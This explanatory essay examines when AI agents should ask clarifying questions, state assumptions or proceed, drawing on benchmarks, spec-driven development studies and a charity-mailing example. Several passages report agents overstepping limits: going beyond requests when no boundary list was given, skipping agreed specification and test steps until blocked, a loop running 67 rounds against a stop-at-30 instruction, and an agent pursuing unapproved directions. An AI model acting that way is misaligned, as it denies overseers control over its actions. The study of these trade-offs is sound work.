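Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether to ask questions, in 100 runs each on TheAgentCompany tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through the run for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is late to ask about a missing goal, though perhaps acceptable for a missing input.

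The paper calls these sessions unscripted, but the instructions warned the agents that the task "may be missing critical information" and told them to ask for it. Without this warning they would probably have asked less. The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. In *LHAW*, on the same test, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%, so it would be a mistake to treat "never asks" as a fixed trait of a model. All three models date from late 2025.

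We can't tell from these runs whether asking helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of them and GPT-5.2 in 3%, but the two models differ in many ways besides how they ask.

### Gaps that nobody could have asked about earlier

*LHAW* and the timing experiment both withheld details that existed from the start, so their results measure the harm from waiting for an answer that was already available. They do not show that an agent could have settled a choice sooner if that choice emerged only during the work.

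When an agent discovers a choice during a job, delay should be measured from when the choice becomes visible. If the agent finds the 140 pairs 30% of the way through, the results for answers at 10% are irrelevant. The useful comparison is between asking at 30% and asking at 50%, or never. The experiments support asking promptly once the pairs appear, because more work builds up on a guess the longer the agent waits. They do not measure whether agents notice such choices, but *HIL-BENCH* does.

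The bound does not hold when the person has not yet formed a preference. The formula assumes that an answer is worth most at the start, but the director's answer about the gift amount is worth more later. If *q* is the chance that she will later disagree with her own answer, asking saves (*p* − *q*) × *L* − *c*. Suppose, with the earlier figures, that her answer has a 30% chance of being wrong if she gives it before seeing anything and a 5% chance if she gives it after reading two sample letters.

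| When the agent asks | Chance her answer is wrong | Net saving |
|---|---|---|
| Before any letter exists | 30% | 0.10 × 60 − 5 = 1 minute |
| After two sample letters | 5% | 0.35 × 60 − 5 = 16 minutes |

Reading the samples might take two minutes, which still leaves 14. An answer here becomes more valuable once the work begins and less valuable as letters accumulate, so the best time to ask is just after the first samples, before the other 398 letters. The same applies to *ACCORD*'s triggered preferences, where the agent has to mention an option before the user can care about it.

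An agent can't always tell which kind of gap it is facing. One easy test is to ask early and allow "I don't know yet" as an answer. If the director says that, the agent should come back with a sample.

### What an agent can do instead of asking

The 60 minutes in the first calculation included both the agent's time and the director's. Suppose the agent spends 50 of those minutes rewriting letters while she does something else, and she spends the other 10 checking the new batch. If she doesn't mind how long the agent takes, guessing uses an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes of her time, which is less than the 5 minutes a question takes. The agent should then guess, as long as she finds out before anything goes out.

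That condition separates a stated assumption from a silent one. The agent can write separate letters and say at the top of its report that 140 pairs share an address and that it has treated them as unconnected people. If the director disagrees, she says so and loses ten minutes, whereas a silent guess gives her no chance to object. But a stated assumption becomes a default, and people tend to leave defaults alone. Stating the assumption works better for choices she would recognise as wrong when she read about them than for matters of taste.

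If she is in meetings until the afternoon, the agent can send its question and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer, so it commits to neither option while it waits. The pairs account for 280 of the 400 letters, so the agent can still write the other 120 and work out which donors have opted out of post. This is often the best course, but the agent has to know which parts of the job depend on which choices. It also fails when a choice affects the whole job, as the decision whether to mention the gift affects all 400 letters.

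Preparing two versions also avoids waiting. The agent could write a joint letter and two separate ones for each pair, and the director could choose between them when she is free. This is easier for an agent than for a human assistant. But the number of versions doubles with each independent yes-or-no choice, so five such choices would need 32 complete mailings, and she would not want to read even two. For matters of taste, two sample letters would work better than two full mailings.

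The agent should stop when all the remaining work depends on the answer and the next step cannot be reversed. For the mailing, that moment comes just before posting. If the director has not said what to do about donors who refused post, the agent should leave their letters out of the batch, tell her, and wait for her answer.

### What interruptions cost

In the five minutes a question takes, the director has to stop what she was doing, remember what the mailing was about, type a reply, and find her place again. Gulati and colleagues point to older research on interruptions. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey found that the effects of an interruption depend on when it arrives during a person's task. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke found that people who were interrupted finished faster but felt more stress. An agent usually doesn't know what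 the director is doing when it sends her a message.

Grouping questions helps because much of the time they take from the user goes to the interruption itself. If switching attention takes four minutes and each answer takes one, five separate questions take 25 minutes, while a single message with all five takes nine. But the agent has to hold back the early questions until it has the later ones, and may build on guesses in the meantime. Grouping therefore works best when the agent can survey the files quickly at the start, or has other work that doesn't depend on the answers. The questions must also be easy to answer one by one. Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in agents' questions, and the most common was asking several things in one question.

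People also answer less carefully when an agent asks often. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval by default before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A director who has approved thirty harmless requests may well approve posting the letters too.

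### What developers tell their agents

OpenAI and Anthropic, in their published guidance on how their models should behave, mostly leave it to the model to judge when to ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. An earlier version paired asking with stating assumptions, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's list of its rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. For agents, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) emphasizes carrying on with the task, and expects them to fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

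Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to infer what people reasonably want without making too many assumptions, and to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It also says that Claude should ideally raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandoning it midway, just as a surgeon with doubts should decline to operate rather than stop partway through. That advice concerns doubts about whether to do a task at all, so it doesn't rule out asking questions during the work, which is the earliest an agent can ask about a choice it discovers only then.

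Neither company's published principles give a threshold such as the one-in-twelve chance in the first calculation. The instructions inside a product can be more specific. *Executing Actions with Care*, an unofficial copy of part of Claude Code's instructions, lets the agent take local, reversible actions freely but requires it to check with the user before any that are hard to reverse or affect shared systems. The stated reason is that pausing does little harm, while an unwanted action can do a great deal.

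In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco reports finding a stronger instruction in the program on his own computer in July 2026. It tells the agent that the user is not watching and can't answer questions during the task, so the agent should proceed with reversible actions and stop only for destructive ones or real changes of scope. The program adds this text only under certain settings, which Milco could not identify. He objected that he was watching, and that the agent kept going in directions he had not approved. He wrote a counter-instruction that tells the agent to refer every technical decision with more than one defensible answer to him.

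The disagreement is partly factual, because the time lost by asking depends on whether the user is available. If the user is at the screen, a question might take one minute, and if a wrong guess would waste 60 minutes, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above one in sixty. If the user is asleep, waiting for an answer would use up the rest of the night, so the agent should continue with anything it can undo. Pu and colleagues' experiment with the supervisor and the busy executive suggests that agents adjust when told which situation they are in, so a false statement about the user's availability is likely to make them ask too often or too rarely.

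Reversibility is also an incomplete test. The director can replace 400 letters that are still on a screen, so a rule based on reversibility would let the agent choose between joint and separate letters without asking. But a wrong choice would still take her time to correct, and she can reverse it only if she knows about it. The agent should therefore also have to list the choices it made.

### How often agents ask in real use

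Anthropic's data show that its agents stop to ask questions during ordinary work. In the company's 2026 user study, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a blog post by the software company Cosmic. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest.

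Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that the most common reason for an agent to stop was to present a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information (21%). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. This fits the idea that many questions arise from the work rather than from a careless instruction, but it doesn't prove it, because the user may have had a preferred approach all along and not mentioned it. When people interrupted Claude, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context, some of which they could presumably have given at the start.

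These figures cover only the questions Claude asked, not the choices it made without asking, so they can't show how many gaps it missed. They do suggest when failing to ask is most dangerous. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that most agent actions in the study were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction were irreversible, such as sending messages to outsiders. An agent that always asked before irreversible actions would seldom interrupt anyone. For the charity, it would ask once, before the letters go out.

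## How much should be specified before the work starts?

At the start, the director can tell the agent to check with her before it posts anything. She could also specify who signs, what counts as a household, how long a letter should be and how to greet an 84-year-old donor. Software developers also have to decide how much to specify when they hand work to coding agents, and since 2025 many have adopted a method that begins with a written specification. Most of the evidence on this question therefore comes from software, where people can describe what they want more exactly than the director can describe a warm letter.

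### The case for writing it down first

An agent has to guess whatever the delegator knows but leaves out. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, give the example of a request to make a database query "fast". A colleague would probably ask how fast and under what load, but an agent may choose its own answers and return code that looks finished. The developer then can't easily tell her own assumptions from the agent's. Clarifying a missing goal is also much less useful once the agent has built on a guess.

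Written limits can also change what an agent does on a harmless task. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes an experiment by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of scenarios. When the prompt ended with a list of what the agent could and could not do, Claude Code, running the GLM-4.6 model, never went beyond the request. When the researchers removed only that list, it went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs. Qu and colleagues warn that the result with the list shows only that the agent can follow a stated boundary, not that it can work one out. That is a good reason for delegators to state the boundary.

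A specification also gives people something to correct before any work depends on it. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed developers who said that writing a specification, or reading one that an agent had drafted, showed them what they had not yet decided. Colleagues and the next agent can also read the specification, whereas instructions in a chat are usually lost when the session ends.

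### Spec-driven development in practice

In spec-driven development, developers and an agent write a specification of the software, a plan for building it and a list of tasks before the agent writes any code. The agent works from these documents rather than from a conversation. The main promoters are companies that make tools for the method. Amazon's Kiro has separate documents for requirements, design and tasks. GitHub's Spec Kit takes the user through specifying, planning, listing tasks and building. Fission AI's OpenSpec also archives each completed change. The sequence resembles the one Royce drew in 1970, but an agent can draft the documents in minutes and read them in ordinary language, which weakens the old objection that specifications take too long to write.

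Agarwal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Google, found specification files in 73,030 public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Nearly all the files date from 2025 or later. One automated account created 13,749 of the projects, so the total overstates how many people use specification files. They also interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built specification tools, analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments, and closely examined 266 active projects.

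Most of these developers wrote specifications for large new features and skipped them for small tasks, bugs and urgent repairs. Agents drafted most of the specifications, and most tool users read only parts of them or had another agent review them. An estimated 77.6% of the specifications in the 266 projects described how to build the software as well as what it should do, although users of OpenSpec and Spec Kit are instructed to leave out such detail. That detail soon goes out of date. If a specification gives a login expiry of 30 minutes and a later change makes it 60, someone has to update the document, or the next agent may rely on the old figure.

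It is less clear whether the method improves the software. Most interviewees thought agents worked more reliably from specifications, but they couldn't separate this benefit from improvements in the models over the same period. One team reported on Reddit that the method used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as direct prompting and took about twice as long. The team concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come more from the developer working out her goals before delegating than from the agent having the document. They propose comparing specifications given to the agent with specifications the developer writes but withholds.

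Claudino and colleagues scored the specifications of 114 projects against an international standard for software requirements. Projects in the top third devoted 11.8% of their recorded code changes to fixing bugs, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. But the top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with three in the bottom third, so their better specifications may reflect larger and better-organised teams. The researchers treat the association as a hypothesis to test.

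Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried several tools for *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025). When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit generated so many repetitive documents that she would rather have reviewed the code. The agents still didn't follow all the instructions, and one mistook notes about existing parts of a program for a request to build them again. Böckeler doubted that long specifications were the way to stay in control, since developers had usually done better with small steps. This was one engineer's trial of early tools, but the practitioners in the 2026 study also complained about overhead on small changes and agents that strayed from the document.

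More instructions also give an agent more chances to break one. Abdo and Brom cite a test called ANCHOR, which constrains things like which files an agent may change and how it should report. The best system followed 70.1% of the individual constraints, and only 19.0% of tasks met every item on the checklist.

### What happens to an approved plan

Abdo and Brom audited a strict version of the method that they had designed and used themselves. The user must approve a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list, each before work moves to the next stage. An orchestrator agent then gives each task to a new agent, with a list of the files it may change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the project folder with a snapshot from the start and is supposed to stop if it finds a change that no task declared. The audit covers nine pieces of work in seven projects. Five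 of the nine produced books, a research dossier or a research paper, so the audit is more relevant to a mailing than most studies of coding agents.

The agents doing the tasks kept to their lists almost perfectly, leaving one undeclared change in the project folder. But the orchestrator recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Most came from the computing environment or from the authors, who had asked for something new during the work. The orchestrator stopped in only four of those cases. The workflow had no rule for amending the task list during execution, so the orchestrators added numbered amendments, which the authors approved.

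Two people who had approved every stage of their own plan still found things to change once they saw the work. The planning stages did catch problems early: a reviewing agent reported a fault serious enough to block progress in 15 of the 20 documents whose first reviews could be analysed. Every planned task was finished in only five of the nine pieces of work. But the audit has no comparison group, so it can't show whether a shorter plan would have done as well.

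### The same requirements, delivered in three ways

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the alternatives directly. Its test, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks, each of which extends an existing open-source program over two to eight stages. One task extends Excalidraw, a drawing tool. The user first asks for a menu that can grow a diagram from a selected shape. Later, the user asks for the menu to create connected shapes, for the connectors to bend when someone drags a shape, and for blur and clipping effects. Automatic checks test each stage and retest the earlier ones.

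Twelve models attempted every task in three ways, for a total of 2,196 runs. In the first, the agent received the complete specification and had one session to build everything. In the second, it received one stage at a time and gave one response to each. In the third, it also received reports of what was failing and had up to two chances to make corrections at each stage. The final requirements and checks were identical in all three. The table shows the results for all models together and for GPT-6 Astra, which did best.

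| How the requirements arrived | Tasks completed, all models | Tasks completed, GPT-6 Astra | Average tokens per run | Tokens per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% | 6.9 million | 17.0 million |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% | 12.1 million | 23.4 million |
| In stages, with corrections | 64.1% | 72.1% | 17.8 million | 27.8 million |

All 12 models completed more tasks in stages than with the full specification. The gains ranged from 4.9 to 19.7 percentage points and averaged 11.3 (95% interval 6.1 to 18.6). In total, 130 attempts failed with the full specification but succeeded in stages, while 47 did the opposite. On the nine TypeScript tasks, which have more stages than average, success was slightly lower in stages (10.2%) than with the full specification (12.0%).

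These results do not show that the director should hold back what she knows. An agent with the full specification had one session, while an agent working in stages had several, each with a new request to focus on, and the staged agent used 75% more tokens. A fairer test, which Feng and colleagues did not try, would give the agent the whole specification and then take it through the work in stages. Spec-driven tools do something similar when they split a specification into tasks, so the 40.3% does not measure how well those tools work.

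The staged requests also contained a little extra information. Before each one, the test checked which new behaviours already worked, and the request covered only the missing ones. An agent given the full specification had to find its own omissions.

Corrections probably explain only part of the rise from 51.6% to 64.1%. In 119 cases, a model failed with stages alone and succeeded in the version that allowed corrections. But in 57 of these, the successful run never received a correction, so the difference must have come from variation between runs. When a stage failed and the agent received a report, it fixed everything within two attempts only 15.4% of the time.

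The most important limitation for a delegator is that the researchers fixed the target before any agent started. Each request from their simulated user adds to the earlier ones and never contradicts them, so FeatureLoop tests how to deliver requirements that someone has already worked out. Real people make mistakes in full specifications, which would make the first method do worse, but they also reverse their early requests, which would make the staged methods do worse. The simulated user's reports come from a language model that sees the check results, and a real person would notice fewer failures.

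### What the agent could have known

Feng and colleagues also examined the 147 groups of requirements that arrived after the first stage and asked what an agent could have foreseen from the earlier requests. The numbers in the table come from the labels in their appendix.

| What the earlier requests supported | Groups |
|---|---|
| The need and the main behaviour were clear, and building them early carried little risk | 16 |
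| The need was clear, but the exact behaviour was open | 25 |
| The need and the main behaviour were clear, but a wrong guess would do serious damage | 1 |
| There was a weak hint, which an agent could have followed up by reasoning or trying the program | 20 |
| The group needed new information from the user or a discovery not available earlier | 85 |

Agents seldom met a requirement before it was requested. They did so in 24.6% of opportunities with the 16 safe groups, and in one of 956 opportunities with the 85 groups in the last row. But once the request for one of those 85 arrived, they implemented it correctly on the first attempt 77.3% of the time.

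Many of the 85 out of 147 may be details that the test's designers withheld, so the figure is not the share of requirements that nobody could have stated at the start. The label concerns what the agent could have known, and the designers knew all the requirements. In 32 of the 147 groups, the new request was for a separate capability that had only the program in common with the previous request. One task asks for a check on a web server's modules and then for a tool that formats lengths of time, and anyone who wanted both could have asked for both at the start. The labels also depend partly on judgement. Language models made the first set, one author reviewed them all, and the final confidence rating was high for 65 of the 147.

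### Why an earlier test found the opposite

Many people took *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) as a warning against giving instructions bit by bit. The paper split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving mathematical word problems into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, scores averaged 39% lower than with the complete instruction. Models that received all the pieces in a single message did almost as well as with the original instruction, so the loss came from spreading the instruction over several turns. Models tended to answer too soon, fill the gaps with assumptions, and rely on those early answers after new pieces had arrived.

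Those models are now old, and newer ones may recover better. But in the timing experiment, agents from late 2025 still did worse when they learned a missing goal late. Better models are probably only part of the reason FeatureLoop's results point in the opposite direction.

The two tests also divide the work differently. Laban and colleagues split up a single question. A word problem with a number missing has no correct answer yet, so any answer the model gives at that point is a guess that it will have to take back. Each FeatureLoop stage is a complete job. A working menu is a correct response to the first request, and the connectors add to it. The designers confirmed this by building a reference solution in which each stage worked and kept working through all the later ones. FeatureLoop's agents also had a full session for each stage and files they could reopen and test, while the models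 Laban and colleagues tested had only a conversation.

Even so, some of the older problem remains. In FeatureLoop, 11.4% of the requirements that had passed a check failed a later one, and about one in ten responses that correctly met a new request left an earlier requirement unmet.

Together, the tests suggest that a delegator should fully specify each piece of work she hands over but can hold back whole pieces until later. The director could first ask for the merged list, telling the agent everything she knows about merging, and then ask for the letters once the list is right. If she asked for the letters and mentioned the signatory only after the agent had written 200 of them, she would recreate the conditions in which the older models got lost.

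### Knowable and discoverable requirements

A delegator can give complete instructions only about what she can state. In *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce*, Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti (2026) offer a way to tell what she can state, based on an exam-grading system at the University of St. Gallen. One of the three, who teaches software engineering, built the first version in three working days without writing any code by hand. In the finished system, a language model proposes a score for each answer, and the teacher accepts or overrides it.

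On the third day she wanted a report that students could use in meetings about their grades. She specified checkboxes showing which criteria an answer had met, and the coding assistant built them as specified. The feature passed its tests, but it was wrong because the students needed feedback they could read. She arrived at explanations drafted by the AI after two revisions, which took minutes each.

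Weber and colleagues call a requirement knowable if people can state it in advance, and discoverable if it becomes clear only when someone uses a working version. In their project, data protection, data structure and grading steps were knowable, so they wrote specifications and tests for them first. Much of the interface was discoverable, and the developer worked it out by having the assistant build something and reacting to it. They describe the two as ends of a spectrum, since even the data-protection work involved interface decisions that she could settle only by trying them. The division fits the 1984 experiment, where teams that specified first wrote more robust programs and teams that prototyped wrote programs that were easier to use.

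The checkboxes also show that a detailed specification can hide a gap. The developer described a mechanism but left out the purpose she cared about. If she had also written that students should understand why they lost marks, the assistant would at least have had grounds to question the checkboxes.

By contrast, one rule she wrote on the first day, that the system must never accept a score suggested by the AI without an action by the teacher, needed no revision. She turned it into acceptance criteria and then into tests, and it still applied as the screens changed because it did not depend on what they looked like.

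This is a report by three people on their own project. The conditions were unusually good for discovery because the developer was also the user and the expert, and could judge each version as soon as it appeared. If every version had to wait a week for a client, it would make sense to settle more in advance. Weber and colleagues accept that their gains may be smaller when other people are needed to judge a result.

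Some checks did not happen even with the person judging the work at the screen. On the fifth day the assistant made a long run of changes without pausing for the agreed steps, and only five of that day's 39 code changes had a specification. The developer then blocked it from writing directly to the main copy of the program. After that, 26 of 27 code changes came with a test. Abdo and Brom cite a similar case from scientific software, in which an automated loop ran for 67 rounds although its prompt told it to stop at 30.

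### A division of labour

Whether to settle a choice before the work starts depends on whether the delegator can decide now, whether seeing the work would improve her decision, and how bad a wrong decision would be. Purpose, permissions, hard limits and irreversible steps should be specified first, because the delegator usually knows them, a draft seldom changes them, and an agent that gets them wrong may do irreparable damage. Simple facts, such as who signs a letter, also belong at the start because they take seconds to write. Decisions about taste and layout should wait for a draft, and decisions about odd cases should wait until the agent has found them.

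| When | What the director settles | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Donors should feel that someone noticed their gift. The chair signs. The agent may read both lists but not alter the originals or share them. It must not contact people in a way they have refused. Nothing goes to the printer without her approval. | She knows these things already, and some mistakes would be impossible to undo. |
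| After the agent has read both lists | Whether the 140 pairs get one letter or two, and how to thank donors who refuse post | The facts are in the files, and no letters depend on them yet. |
| After two or three sample letters | Whether to state the amount, and the greeting, length and layout | She has no view until she reads a letter. |
| Before printing | The finished batch, with a list of the agent's assumptions and the donors it left out | This is the last point at which changes are easy. |

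Suppose she spends ten minutes on the brief, five on the questions about the lists, ten on the samples and ten on the final check, or 35 minutes in total. Writing all thirty rules in advance would take an hour, and she would still have to check the letters. These figures are invented, and the rules would be more useful if the mailing were repeated.

The example also shows why limits are easier to write early than preferences. The director doesn't know that some donors have opted out of post, but an instruction not to contact people in ways they have refused covers them anyway. For those donors, the instruction conflicts with her request for letters by post, and the agent has to follow the limit. A general preference such as "be warm" doesn't settle whether to mention £25, and a longer description of warmth probably wouldn't either.

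However, sorting choices by subject can go wrong. Some of the 140 pairs are tenants who barely know each other, and one may open the other's letter by mistake. For those donors, stating the amount risks revealing what someone gave, even though whether to mention it looks like a matter of taste. The agent should therefore decide how to treat a choice based on the harm a wrong answer could do, even if the choice is about wording.

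The purpose should be specified at the start, but it can change. The director may realise while reading the samples that she also wants people to give again in the spring. Writers sometimes replace their main goal as they write, and the practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study said that their intent kept developing while they built. Specifying the purpose first therefore means only that the agent may not change it on its own. Permissions need more protection. If the director hurriedly writes "we need these out today", the agent may work faster or ask her to approve the batch sooner, but it should not treat the message as approval.

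Hard limits work best if they don't depend on the agent remembering them. For example, the charity can withhold the password for the printing firm's website from the agent. The brief should still mention the limit, so that the agent plans for a pause instead of looking for a way around it.

### When there are too few people to watch

This arrangement brings the director back to the work three times, which she can manage for one mailing, but someone who delegates dozens of jobs a day can't do that for each of them. FeatureLoop gives a rough idea of the load. In the version with corrections, the user sent an average of 2.27 new requests and 2.35 corrections per task. At five minutes a message, twenty tasks a day would take nearly eight hours, not counting the time spent finding out what was wrong.

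A fuller specification does not solve the shortage of attention, because people have to read it too. Most tool users in the study by Agarwal and colleagues did not read their specifications in full. One practitioner said of an agent's changes, "a thousand lines of changes in one operation, I'm not reading it". If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a misunderstanding can pass through all three, with nobody in a position to catch it.

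Some of the load on the user is also unnecessary, since about half of the messages in FeatureLoop reported failures of things she had already asked for and required no decision from her. Feng and colleagues found that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent had not tested the feature the way a user would reach it, or had tested a substitute. An agent that checked its own work properly would send her fewer broken versions, leaving her time for the choices only she can make.

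How much the director checks can also depend on the stakes. For an internal list that nobody outside the charity will see, the director could skip the samples, accept the assumptions the agent reports, and correct them next time. If ten local branches send the same letter, one review of the samples can cover all ten, and each branch only has to settle its own unusual cases. Every job should still require approval before an irreversible step, but most jobs have few such steps.

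### When the agent remembers past choices

An agent with a record of earlier decisions could ask far fewer questions. The record is a good replacement for asking about withheld details. Once the director has named the signatory, she shouldn't have to do it again next December unless something has changed. Abdo and Brom report that a project memory, which their agents could consult in later work, carried lessons forward in two of their seven projects.

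But an old record can mislead an agent. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment in which two coding agents made 320 runs on projects whose instruction files were out of date. When nobody had corrected the instructions, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the old file, even though the existing code showed a different practice. The charity's agent might keep using the name of a chair who has resigned.

Memory is also weak evidence of a preference that the agent's own sample helped to form. If the director approved the only letter she saw and the agent recorded "state the amount", next year it will apply this as if she had compared alternatives. The agent should therefore record the options she saw along with her choice. Memory also can't settle a discovered choice of a kind that has never come up before. Last year's decision about couples with different surnames may help with this year's pairs,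 but it won't cover a care home where eleven donors share one address.

Weber and colleagues keep records that allow for this. Each contains a decision, the assumptions behind it and a condition for revisiting it. They began the practice after edits to one exam appeared in another, a serious fault they traced to an unwritten assumption about question numbers. When a later change to the program strained a recorded assumption, they noticed because of the record. In the director's entry, the reason for leaving the amount out of letters might be that, for gifts under £100, she thought the figure read like a receipt. The condition might be that the agent should ask again if a gift is much larger or a donor needs the figure for a tax return. In an ordinary year the agent would follow the entry without asking her, and when someone gives £5,000 it would show her two letters.
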